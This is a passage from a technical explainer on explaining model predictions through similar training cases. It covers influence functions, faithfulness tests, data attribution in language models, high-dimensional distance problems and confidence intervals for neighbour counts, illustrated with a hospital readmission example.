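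Soria and colleagues also tried to shorten the lists with geometry. If a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak, and the royal beak is at distance 10 from the emperor beak, the patch must be between 9 and 11 from the emperor beak, so the explanation doesn't need to state that distance. This worked well on small images, cutting the average for correct predictions on CIFAR-10 from 36.9 facts to 6.6. For the birds, correct predictions needed 671 facts, each linking one patch to one prototype, which is too many for anyone to read. Incorrect predictions needed all 98,000 possible facts. A tighter geometric method ran past a two-day limit on some of the collections with larger images. These methods still take less computation than earlier formal ones, which call an external solver to reason about individual pixels.

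Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading. This is a little too strong, because their check allows any combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. A short explanation that fails the check does not guarantee the prediction, but there may be no actual picture that fits the explanation and gets a different prediction.

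The guarantee also depends on how a network measures similarity. Many newer designs use cosine similarity, and the usual way to turn that into a distance, 1 minus the similarity, breaks the triangle inequality that the guarantee relies on. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) restores the inequality by using the angle between the two lists of numbers being compared.

A guaranteed explanation can still baffle a person, because it describes similarity as the network measures it. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that changes too small to see could make ProtoPNet find a prototype in an arbitrary part of an image. Ordinary JPEG compression also sharply lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores for patches that still looked alike to people. According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, the problem remains unresolved. The review shows a bird that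 another prototype network matched to fragments with scores of 0.960 to 0.993, although a person may see little resemblance. If a hospital used such a network to read chest X-rays, a doctor could learn which fragment raised the score and still not know what the two images had in common.

### Similar cases and influential cases

Past patients affect a typical readmission model only through training, so a search meant to show where a prediction came from has to find the training patients who affected that prediction. The *influence* of a training case is how much the prediction would change if the model had been trained without that case.

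A similar case may have little influence on the prediction. Suppose the hospital trained its model on 50,000 patients, 400 of whom closely resemble the patient about to go home. If the nearest one were left out of the training data, the model could still learn the same pattern from the other 399, and the predicted risk would hardly change.

A training case can influence a prediction without resembling the case being predicted, and one with the right outcome can even make the prediction worse. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two images as having so little in common.

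Retraining a model without each case in turn would be far too slow. Koh and Liang instead adapted a formula from statistics, the *influence function*, that estimates the effect from the finished model:

influence(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is a training case and q is the query case, each with its features and outcome.
- θ is the set of parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training.
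- L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a case.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised T means that the formula multiplies the query's gradient, entry by entry, with the training case's gradient after H⁻¹ has adjusted it, and adds up the products.

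The result is the rate at which the loss on the query case changes as the training case gains weight. Removing one of n training cases changes that loss by about −influence/n. For example, if a model has a single parameter, the query's gradient is −2, the training case's gradient is −3 and H is 6, then the influence is −(−2 × −3)/6 = −1. With 1,000 training cases, removing this one would raise the loss on the query by about 0.001, so the case helped slightly. The hospital doesn't yet know whether the patient will return, so it would have to use the predicted outcome to calculate the query's loss.

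Koh and Liang showed how influence differs from similarity in a simple logistic model. A training case that the model fits badly has more influence, so outliers can have a large effect. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, also accounts for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other training cases. A case that shifts the parameters in an unusual direction raises that loss only slightly, so it has more influence.

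Koh and Liang tested their influence estimates on a logistic model of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential cases in turn and retraining. The estimates closely matched the actual changes. But the derivation of the influence formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Large neural networks rarely satisfy either condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that, for language models, the formula approximates something other than the effect of retraining without the case.

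### Testing whether a search follows the model

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed minimum requirements for any method that explains a prediction by similar training cases. It compared 14 ways of scoring relevance on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets.

A test of faithfulness borrowed from earlier work on image explanations replaces the trained model with one whose weights are random. If a search depends on the model, it should then rank the training cases quite differently. Searches on the raw inputs failed because they don't use the model. For example, a hospital that searches by age, diagnosis and earlier admissions, with weights set by hand, would get the same twenty patients even if the model's weights were random. Comparing activity across all the network's layers also failed, since on some data the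 rankings from the trained and random models had a correlation above 0.7. Comparing only the last hidden layer passed when the measure was distance or cosine similarity, and so did all five methods that use gradients. Passing shows that the search depends on the model in some way, but it doesn't show how the model reached its prediction.

Hanawa and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked training case had the outcome that the model predicted. They meant this as a test of plausibility, because users may dismiss an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". Cosine similarity between gradients passed 99.6% of the time on average, compared with 88.8% for cosine similarity in the last layer and 37.2% for influence functions. In a harder version, they randomly merged the original classes into two and required the retrieved case to come from the same original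 class as the case being explained. Gradient cosine passed 75.3% of the time and influence functions 30.9%.

Influence functions did badly because a few training cases had very large gradients. The formula multiplies gradients without correcting for their size, so these cases kept ranking highest whatever the query. Cosine similarity removes the effect of size, and Hanawa and colleagues recommended it based on these results.

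Following that recommendation would be a mistake for the hospital. A training case's gradient depends on its recorded outcome, and Hanawa and colleagues show that this is part of why gradient cosine matches outcomes so well. In a logistic model with two outcomes and no negative features, every case with the predicted outcome scores at least as high as every case with the other outcome. Whenever the model predicted readmission, all 20 patients on the screen would be ones who had returned. The search would pass the outcome test perfectly, but the count of returning patients would be useless.

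Base rates distort this test, as they do any count of matching outcomes. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) reuses the test and gives the pass rate for random choices as 1 divided by the number of classes, assuming classes of equal size. At the hospital, 85% of patients do not return, so a randomly chosen patient would pass 85% of the time when the model predicted no readmission.

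Researchers can also measure how well the formula behind a search imitates the model. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) fits a linear formula around the part of the decision boundary nearest the query, then uses it to find similar training cases. The distance between a training case and the query is the difference between the formula's results for the two, multiplied by their ordinary distance. If a model predicts house values from floor area alone, two houses with the same area are at distance zero, however much their ages differ.

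Adhikari and colleagues compared LEAFAGE with LIME, a well-known method that fits its linear formula to artificial cases around the query. They measured how well each formula's scores agreed with the model's on nearby test cases, where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. They tested 36 combinations of model and data. LIME did significantly better in 11 of the 18 with linear models, and LEAFAGE did better in 5 of the 18 with non-linear models. These counts hardly support the paper's summary that LEAFAGE performs better overall. For a decision tree on artificial data with heavily overlapping classes, LEAFAGE scored 65.0 and LIME 59.5, so neither followed the model closely. The scores also measure only the linear formula, not the houses shown as examples. A formula can match the model well in a region where the library has no good examples.

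The most direct test is to remove the retrieved cases, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes such a test for GPT-2, an early language model. It ranks blocks of training text by their total influence on 50 test passages, removes between 50 and 300 of the top-ranked blocks and retrains. It then compares how well the model predicts the passages with how well it does after the same number of random blocks are removed. The hospital could likewise remove the twenty patients, retrain and check whether the predicted risk falls further than it does when twenty random patients are removed. It should repeat this several times, because chance differences in retraining can also shift a prediction.

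A null result would be hard to interpret. If the training data contains 400 similar patients, removing twenty may not change the prediction, even though the model learned it from the whole group. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* warns that influence scores can miss this redundancy too. Its experiments removed whole groups of sentences, which required training 270 small language models.

### What language models have added

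Since Hanawa's tests, much of the research has moved to language models, where the retrieved cases are passages of training text. The results have made it harder to use similarity as a proxy for influence.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts, once by BM25, a standard measure of shared words, and once by estimated influence. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the two lists of the top 100 documents had 11 in common on average. Unrelated rankings would share 0.1 on average, so the overlap is above chance, but most of the documents most similar to a prompt were not among the most influential. With a cruder influence estimate that leaves out the Hessian, the overlap was 1%.

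Embeddings do no better as a substitute. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The rankings from gradient-based methods were almost uncorrelated with those from embeddings. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. They advise anyone who uses a method that needs little compute to narrow the search for one that needs more to choose two methods of the same type.

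These comparisons don't establish which ranking is right. To test that, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept the test items that only the model trained on all the sentences got right, then checked whether the removed sentences appeared among the ten ranked most influential. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten were of the removed kind. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while a plain word search reached 100%. Some of the apparent misses were still relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

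Facts were harder, with a best result of 35%. For a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top ten sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The model may well have learned partly from such sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the text that supported the facts, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A sentence that states a fact is good evidence that the fact was in the training data, but the model could often get the fact right without that sentence.

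Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for gradient size, the problem that Hanawa and colleagues had identified, but this also gave extra weight to very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such fragments made up 22% of the top results for facts. *Select or Project?* (2026) proposes a simpler check, which is to paraphrase a training example and see whether the method ranks the original first. A method that fails this check is unlikely to trace less obvious connections.

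Some designers have responded by making a weaker claim about the retrieved cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves training text with the same encoder that feeds its predictions. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", the paper presents the results as text that the model represents as similar, and makes no claim about influence. A hospital that searches its model's own embedding could accurately describe its twenty patients in the same way.

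### When an unfaithful case is still good evidence

There is good reason to show similar patients even when they reveal little about the model. Fourteen of the twenty came back to hospital, and that would remain true if the model's weights were random. These cases can still support the answer if they meet Leake's conditions, that similar patients tend to have similar outcomes and that the library is sound.

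The wording on the screen also matters. A doctor can use the statement "Of the 20 past patients closest in age, diagnosis and earlier admissions, 14 were readmitted," which describes the patients. But "The model predicts readmission because of these 20 patients" is false unless the prediction came from a vote among their outcomes.

Even then, the twenty cases may add less evidence than they seem to. If the model trained on the same records, its prediction already draws on those patients, so a doctor who treats the count as a second opinion is partly counting the same evidence twice. Patients discharged after the hospital trained the model would provide new evidence.

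Faithfulness also trades off against independence. Suppose the model has learned to ignore kidney disease. A search that follows the model closely will ignore it too and mix patients with healthy and failing kidneys. A search that compares kidney function directly is less faithful to the model, but it can find patients whose outcomes contradict the prediction and so expose the mistake.

The defence fails when the question is about the model itself. Suppose one ward used to send its patients home too early, and the model still gives everyone from that ward a high risk even though the practice has stopped. A search by age and diagnosis could still return 20 plausible patients, 14 of whom were readmitted, and nothing on the screen would show that the prediction depended on the ward. The doctor might be right to worry about this patient, but would have no reason to trust the model's prediction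 for the next one.

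## When are the nearest cases not really alike?

The 20 patients that a search ranks as nearest may not resemble the query case in any way that affects readmission. The ranking depends on the units of measurement, which features the hospital included and how many, and, for an embedding, what the model learned to represent. The list looks just as convincing when any of these is poorly chosen.

### Units and ranges

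Straight-line (Euclidean) distance squares the difference in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a bank uses it to find past borrowers who resemble an applicant aged 40 with an income of 50,000. A 70-year-old with an income of 50,100 is at distance √(30² + 100²), or about 104. A 41-year-old with an income of 52,000 is at distance √(1² + 2,000²), or about 2,000. The 70-year-old comes out far closer because one unit of income counts as much as one year of age.

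If the bank had recorded income in thousands, the distances would be 30.0 and 2.2, and the order would reverse even though everyone's age and income stayed the same.

Dividing each difference by the feature's range makes the distance independent of units. If ages span 80 years and incomes span 200,000, the 70-year-old is at a distance of 0.375 and the 41-year-old at 0.016. But one extreme value can stretch a range, as the patient with 40 earlier admissions did. Replacing each income with its rank among all borrowers avoids this, since the highest earner is then only one place above the next highest.

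The ranges still act as hidden weights, so two years of age count as much as 5,000 in income, simply because 2/80 equals 5,000/200,000.

### Features that should not count, and features that should

Suppose only one feature affects readmission. On this feature, scaled from 0 to 1, Patient A differs from the query case by 0.05 and Patient B by 0.5, so A is the better match. This feature makes A's squared distance smaller than B's by 0.5² − 0.05², or about 0.25.

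Now suppose the hospital adds 20 features that have no bearing on readmission, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each one shifts the comparison between A and B at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. All 20 together shift it with a standard deviation of about 1.15, which is much larger than Patient A's advantage of 0.25. Patient B will come out closer than Patient A about 42% of the time. With 100 such features, this rises to about 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

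Leaving out a feature that matters is just as damaging. Suppose the search ignores whether patients live alone. Of the 20 neighbours, 16 live alone, and 13 of them returned. The other four live with a relative, and one of them returned. The total is still 14 out of 20. If the patient about to go home lives with a relative, the more relevant count may be one in four, although four patients are too few for a reliable estimate.

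A hospital can look for omissions like this by splitting the neighbours by recorded features that the search left out, but it can't do this for things that nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked at the bedside.

Including every available feature, so that nothing important is missing, also brings in irrelevant ones. Having a large number of features causes a further problem.

### The curse of dimensionality

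If patients are spread evenly through a square, with one feature along each side, a smaller square that encloses 1% of them needs sides 10% as long, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With d features, the sides must be 0.01^(1/d) as long, which is 63% for 10 features and 95% for 100. If one of the features is age and it spans 80 years, the nearest 1% of patients fall within a band of 8 years when there are two features, 50 years when there are 10, and 76 years when there are 100. With many features, even the nearest patients can differ widely in age and in most other features.

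Distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008), a paper on search methods, gives figures for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube. The median distance from a query to its nearest neighbour is 1.97, and the average distance between two points is 2.87, so the nearest point is 69% as far away as a typical one. With the same number of points in a square, it is only about 1% as far away.

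Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result about this loss of contrast. Let D be the distance from the query to a randomly drawn case, m the number of features and p any positive constant. The theorem states:

if Var(Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ]) → 0 as m → ∞, then P(Dmax ≤ (1 + ε) × Dmin) → 1 for every ε > 0

E is the average, Var is the variance and P is a probability. Dmin and Dmax are the distances to the nearest and farthest cases, and ε is a margin that can be as small as we like. If the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average, the farthest case is eventually almost as close as the nearest. The theorem keeps the number of cases fixed and assumes the query is independent of them.

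The proof divides Dᵖ by its average, giving a ratio with an average of 1. If the variance of that ratio approaches 0, the ratio for every case in the library approaches 1, and so does the largest ratio divided by the smallest. For m independent, evenly spread features and p = 2, the variance is 1.4/m, which is 0.7 for two features, 0.14 for 10 and 0.014 for 100.

Features don't have to be independent to meet the condition. Beyer and colleagues gave examples that meet it even though all the features are correlated with each other, or each new feature varies less than the one before. They also reported that near and far cases can become hard to distinguish with as few as 10 to 15 features.

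They described exceptions. If all the features rise and fall together, the cases lie along a line and adding features changes nothing. If the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, that cluster stands out from the rest, although the cases within it may be hard to rank. A query that nearly duplicates a stored case also has a meaningful nearest neighbour. They advised checking a sample of typical queries for a clear separation between near and far cases.

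Later replies mostly accept the theorem but dispute how well it describes real data. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) argues that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are recorded features. For example, if 50 laboratory results all depend largely on how well a patient's kidneys work, they behave more like one feature than 50. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) adds that k-nearest-neighbours still predicts reasonably well on data with many features, whereas its predictions would be random if the distances had lost all contrast.

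Adding cases to the library increases contrast, but very slowly when there are many dimensions, according to *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012). Switching from distance to cosine similarity doesn't avoid the problem. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that both measures lose contrast, and that for distance the decline is the same across four kinds of artificial data. The paper concludes that the loss of contrast is an intrinsic property of high-dimensional geometry, but that goes too far, because Beyer and colleagues had already identified exceptions.

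The hospital can check whether a patient's neighbours are unusually close by comparing the distance to the 20th neighbour with the median distance to everyone in the library. If these are 3.1 and 3.4, the "similar" patients are hardly closer than a typical patient in the library. If they are 0.9 and 3.4, the neighbours form a distinct group, though the reasons may have nothing to do with readmission.

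### The same few patients on every list

If the library holds 10,000 patients and each has a list of 20 nearest neighbours, a patient appears on 20 other patients' lists on average. When there are many features, some patients, known as *hubs*, can appear on hundreds of lists, while many others appear on none.

Hubs tend to be patients who are close to average in almost everything. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical patient's squared distance from the average patient is about 100. Two typical patients rarely differ from the average in the same ways, so the distance between them is about √(100 + 100), or 14.1. A patient whose squared distance from the average is only 60 is about √(100 + 60), or 12.6, from a typical patient. With two features, being close to the average matters much less, because a patient at the edge of the data usually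 has neighbours at the same edge.

Hubs can distort the count the doctor sees. If five of the 20 neighbours are hubs who all returned, and three of the other 15 returned, the screen shows 8 out of 20, or 40%. Among those other 15, who are there because of something particular to this patient, the figure is 20%. The same five hubs may also raise the count for patients all over the hospital, so a doctor who sees high counts for several patients in one morning may be looking at much the same evidence each time.

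The hospital can detect hubs by counting how often each past patient appears across all the lists. One way to correct for them is to treat a past patient as a neighbour only if the query case would also be among that patient's nearest. Most queries fail this test with a hub, because a hub is close to so many people. However, the test may leave an unusual patient with few neighbours or none.

### What an embedding counts as similar

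An embedding represents whatever helped its model during training, which may have little to do with readmission. Suppose a model learned to predict missing words in discharge notes. The first two numbers in its embedding reflect which department wrote the note, and the third reflects how unstable the patient was. The query case is (5, 0, 2). A stable patient from the same department is (5, 0, −2), at a distance of 4, and an equally unstable patient from another department is (0, 5, 2), at a distance of about 7.1. The search therefore ranks the patient from the same department as more similar, even though that patient has a different level of risk.

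Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) warn in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results. They show that training simple linear models can leave the scale of each number in an embedding undetermined, because a change of scale in one part of the model cancels out in another.

Suppose a model calculates a risk score as 3 times the first number in a patient's embedding plus 1 times the second. The query case is (1, 2) and scores 5, while a past patient is (−1, 3) and scores 0. Their cosine similarity is 0.71. If we divide the second number by 10 for every patient and multiply its weight by 10, every score stays the same, but the two embeddings become (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.3), and their cosine similarity falls to −0.88. Because the scores don't change, we can't use them to choose between the two similarities.

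### Do shared medical codes work better than an embedding?

Hospitals record diagnoses, procedures and medicines as standard codes, so a simple alternative is to count how many codes two patients share. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of shared codes by the number of different codes that appear in either record. If one patient has eight codes, another has six and they share four, the similarity is 4/10, or 0.4.

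Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared this measure with an embedding of each patient's whole sequence of visits. Their system gives a language model the patient's history and notes, plus information about five similar patients, and has it predict whether the patient will die or be readmitted within 15 days. They varied how the system chose the five patients and scored its predictions by Macro F1. This is the average, over the two possible answers, of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

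| How the system chose similar patients | Macro F1, death | Macro F1, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of all visits | 0.8798 | 0.7907 |
| Shared codes, last visit only | 0.8787 | 0.7904 |
| Shared codes, last two visits | 0.8830 | 0.7942 |

Shared codes from the last two visits did best, but by only 0.0032 for death and 0.0035 for readmission. Codes from the last visit alone did slightly worse than the embedding. Each figure is an average of three runs, and Jeon and colleagues report only that the standard deviations between runs were below 0.06. That limit is about 17 times the differences, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

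The test was also indirect, because the similar patients were only one of several inputs. They do seem to help the system, since leaving them out lowered Macro F1 for readmission from 0.871 to 0.805 on an older data set. Changing which five patients the system used made much less difference.

Jeon and colleagues argue for exact codes because conditions with related meanings can carry very different risks. Septic shock, for example, is much more deadly than sepsis, though the two are close in meaning. This is a fair criticism of embeddings, but counting shared codes ignores related meanings altogether. It treats sepsis as no more like septic shock than like a broken wrist, and it also gives a shared code for high blood pressure as much weight as one for a rare cancer. A hospital could still reasonably choose shared codes, because they performed about as well as embeddings and let a doctor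 see exactly what two patients have in common.

### When close neighbours predict almost nothing

PRISM, a system for predicting what will happen to emergency patients, is a harsher test of embeddings (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*). It searches for similar patients twice, once by an embedding of their medical records and once by an embedding of their heart tracings. It then averages the embeddings of the three nearest patients from each search and passes the averages to a language model, which doesn't see how those patients fared.

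As a baseline, Shafiq and colleagues predicted each outcome from its share among the 50 nearest patients, the kind of count shown on the doctor's screen. They evaluated predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The share among neighbours gave 0.526, and the full system gave 0.909.

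Some of the failure may come from rare outcomes. If one patient in 200 has a cardiac arrest, a list of 50 neighbours will usually include no cases, which gives an estimated risk of zero. But rarity may not explain all of the failure, because the average gives equal weight to four groups of outcomes, and one of them, admission to intensive care, is much more common. Shafiq and colleagues limit the finding to the configuration they tested, and a search designed for a single outcome might do far better. Even so, a hospital can't assume that counting neighbours' outcomes will predict well just because the embedding comes from a model with excellent predictions.

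The neighbours carried some useful information. Replacing them with random patients lowered the full system's score from 0.909 to 0.900, about the same as removing them. The benefit varied by task: real neighbours gave better results than random ones on 701 prediction tasks and worse results on 633, with 109 ties. At a second hospital, after further training on local data, the gain was larger (0.861 compared with 0.828).

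The paper also shows an example search for one patient on long-term drug treatment. The three past patients shown have the same discharge code and, like the query patient, high blood sugar and a fast heart rate. Shafiq and colleagues note that they selected this example and that it shows nothing about patients in general. Next to the score of 0.526, the example shows how little we can learn about a search from a few well-matched cases.

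They also caution that "similarity in a learned embedding space is not evidence of shared causation." Patients who look alike on measured features may differ in past treatment, unrecorded illnesses or how their hospitals work. For example, two patients may arrive with the same fast heart rate and the same high blood lactate. One has sepsis, while the other has just had a seizure and will have normal lactate again within hours. An embedding of those measurements would place them side by side, but the first patient's return to hospital would be poor evidence about whether the second will return.

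### Adjusting for the differences that remain

Even a good search rarely finds exact matches. Estate agents have the same problem when they value a house from recent sales nearby, so they adjust each sale price for the differences between the house that sold and the one they are valuing. *Comparables XAI* applies this practice to explaining a model's predictions. An example from its interface uses two houses, here called House A and House B, to value a third, small house. All three are 106 years old and have the same grade of construction.

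| | House to value | House A | Adjustment to A | House B | Adjustment to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1½ | 1½ | none | 1 | +$3,100 |
| Living area (square feet) | 910 | 1,180 | −$76,800 | 1,400 | −$98,700 |
| Condition (2 to 5) | 4 | 3 | +$2,800 | 4 | none |
| Miles from downtown | 2.34 | 2.39 | +$44,800 | 2.45 | +$47,900 |
| Sale price | unknown | $600,000 | | $710,000 | |
| Adjusted price | | $570,700 | | $662,300 | |

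The system adjusts House A one feature at a time to match the house being valued. Shrinking the living area lowers the price to $523,200, improving the condition raises it slightly, and moving the house closer to downtown brings it to $570,700. House A has a similarity weight of 46% and House B has 54%, so the estimate is 0.46 × 570,700 + 0.54 × 662,300, or about $620,200. Without the adjustments, the same weights would give $659,400.

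The adjustments come from the model being explained. A simpler version fits a straight-line formula to the model's predictions around each past case and extends it to the new one. This can be badly wrong when the two cases are far apart and the model's predictions follow a curve. The stepwise version, which the paper calls a trace, fits a chain of short straight lines between the two cases. Training rewards the chain for matching the model's predictions along the way and penalises it for changing many features at once, changing the same feature repeatedly, reversing direction or taking very uneven steps. Tightening most of these restrictions makes the chain easier to read but less faithful to the model.

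The example also shows why someone should inspect the adjustments. Moving House A 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown adds $44,800 to its price. At that rate a full mile would be worth almost $900,000, which reflects a quirk in the fitted formula more than the housing market. The adjustments also don't fully match the model's own predictions. They lower House A's price by only $29,000, while the model predicts $554,400 for House A and $504,600 for the house being valued, a difference of about $50,000.

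### How well adjustment works

The paper's modelling study compared four ways of using past cases: a plain weighted average, a linear regression fitted to the cases, straight-line adjustments and stepwise adjustments. It covered house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. In the house-price tests, which used from one to eight cases, stepwise adjustment came closest both to the true prices and to the model's predictions. Straight-line adjustment came next, and regression did about as poorly as the plain average. Results on the other data sets were broadly similar.

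All four methods improved with more cases and with closer ones, so adjustment didn't remove the need for a good search. As expected, the stepwise method agreed best with the model, because it is trained to do so. The house-price model was wrong by $107,800 on average, and adjustments that follow it closely will carry over some of its mistakes.

An experiment then tested whether people made better estimates. The researchers recruited 330 participants online and assigned each to one of the four methods and to either house prices or salaries. Participants first did four practice problems with the answers revealed. They then saw some problems with one past case and others with two, three or four. For each problem, they gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value, and the researchers took the middle of the range as their estimate.

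Participants with stepwise adjustments made significantly smaller errors than those with the other three methods (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). The other methods did not differ detectably from one another, so straight-line adjustment had no clear benefit over unadjusted cases. The advantage of stepwise adjustment is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure its size.

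Errors in participants' estimates fell when they had two cases instead of one, did not change significantly with a third, and rose again with a fourth (p = 0.0014). Their ranges became narrower with a second case and then stopped improving. But in the modelling study, extra cases kept reducing the error, so the limit is probably how much people can compare at once. If the same is true of doctors, that is another reason to show only two or three of the 20 patients in detail.

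Every participant saw past cases, so the experiment can't show whether having them is better than having none. It compared ways of presenting cases, and the result favours stepwise adjustment. It also doesn't show that participants understood the model better, because they could have improved simply by copying the estimate on the screen. That estimate was already calculated from the cases, and the modelling study had found that the stepwise version was the most accurate. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant described checking that the straight-line adjustments went in a sensible direction and then following the calculated price.

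A hospital can't adjust a single patient's outcome in the same way, because that patient either returned or did not. It can adjust the share:

adjusted share = neighbour share + (model's risk for the query case − model's average risk for the neighbours)

Suppose 70% of the neighbours returned, and the model's predicted risk averages 60% for them and is 45% for the query case. The adjusted share is 70 + (45 − 60), or 55%. The adjustment allows for the neighbours being sicker than this patient in ways the model captures, but it can't allow for anything missing from the records. It also makes the count less independent of the model.

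One of five property professionals interviewed for *Comparables XAI* said that a very large adjustment suggests the houses were not similar enough to begin with. A hospital could apply the same test by showing the 70% next to the 55% and looking for more similar patients whenever the gap is wide.

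## How much does the share of outcomes among similar cases tell us?

The count of 14 out of 20 is an exact fact about past patients. To apply it to the patient about to go home, the doctor has to treat it as an estimate of that patient's *risk*, the proportion who would return within 30 days if the hospital sent home a great many patients exactly like this one. The plain neighbour share is an average:

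neighbour share = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

Each y is 1 for a neighbour who returned and 0 for one who did not. A similarity-weighted share gives each neighbour a weight w, which is larger for closer neighbours:

weighted share = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Either figure can differ from the patient's risk because chance can shift a small count, or because the neighbours' own risks differ from this patient's. Adding neighbours reduces the effect of chance but usually brings in patients who are less similar to this one.

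### What five, twenty or two hundred cases can establish

If twenty patients each had a 70% risk, anything from 10 to 18 of them might well return. A *95% confidence interval* works backwards from the observed count to a range of plausible risks, using a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which copes well with small counts, is:

(p + z²/2k ± z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

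Here p is the neighbour share, k is the number of neighbours and z is 1.96. For 14 of 20 neighbours, the formula gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or 48% to 85%.

| Neighbours who returned | Neighbour share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

A screen that shows only "70%" hides the difference between the last two rows. When five out of five patients return, a risk as low as 57% is still plausible, because five patients with that risk would all return about 6% of the time. The simplest textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/k), gives an interval of 100% to 100% here, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

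Small counts can still be useful. Even the lower limit for 4 of 5 is well above the hospital's base rate of 15%, so the doctor has some reason to think that such patients return more often than most. But the doctor can't tell from five cases whether the risk is nearer 40% or 90%.

### Closer neighbours or more of them

The Wilson formula assumes that the neighbours are a random sample of patients who share one risk. The next table instead assumes that the query case has a true risk of 70% and that the risk of past patients falls by 0.1 percentage points with each place down the ranking. It shows how many percentage points the neighbour share would typically be from 70%.

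| k | Error from less similar neighbours | Typical error from chance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 400 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Statisticians call the error from dissimilar neighbours *bias* and the spread due to chance *variance*. In this example, 100 neighbours would give the doctor a smaller total error than 20, and 400 would be about as bad as five.

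The interval covers only chance error. With 400 neighbours, the expected count is about 200 returns, and the interval for 200 of 400 is 45% to 55%. This looks precise but excludes the true risk of 70%. The hospital can't detect the problem from the count, so it has to find a good k by testing on past patients. It should do this before seeing a patient's neighbours, because choosing k afterwards introduces another error.

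Lee, Maslove and Dubin (2015), in *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data*, ran such a test on 17,152 intensive-care admissions in Boston. The 30-day death rate was 15.1%, close to the readmission rate in the hospital example. For each patient, they found the most similar past patients by cosine similarity and used the share who had died as the prediction, a method they called death counting. The AUROC was 0.759 with 10 neighbours. It rose to 0.783 with 20 and 0.797 with 100, then fell to 0.779 with 500, which was still better than with 10. Any number of neighbours from 40 to 160 gave an AUROC within 0.003 of the best.

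These scores are far better than the 0.526 that Shafiq and colleagues got from counting outcomes among 50 neighbours. It probably helped that Lee and colleagues predicted one fairly common outcome from measurements that doctors already use to judge severity. Death counting also beat two standard severity scores, which reached 0.658 and 0.633. But an ordinary logistic regression scored 0.810 when fitted to all the patients and 0.830 when fitted only to the 6,000 most similar, so a hospital with a decent regression would not rank patients by risk any better by replacing it with a count.

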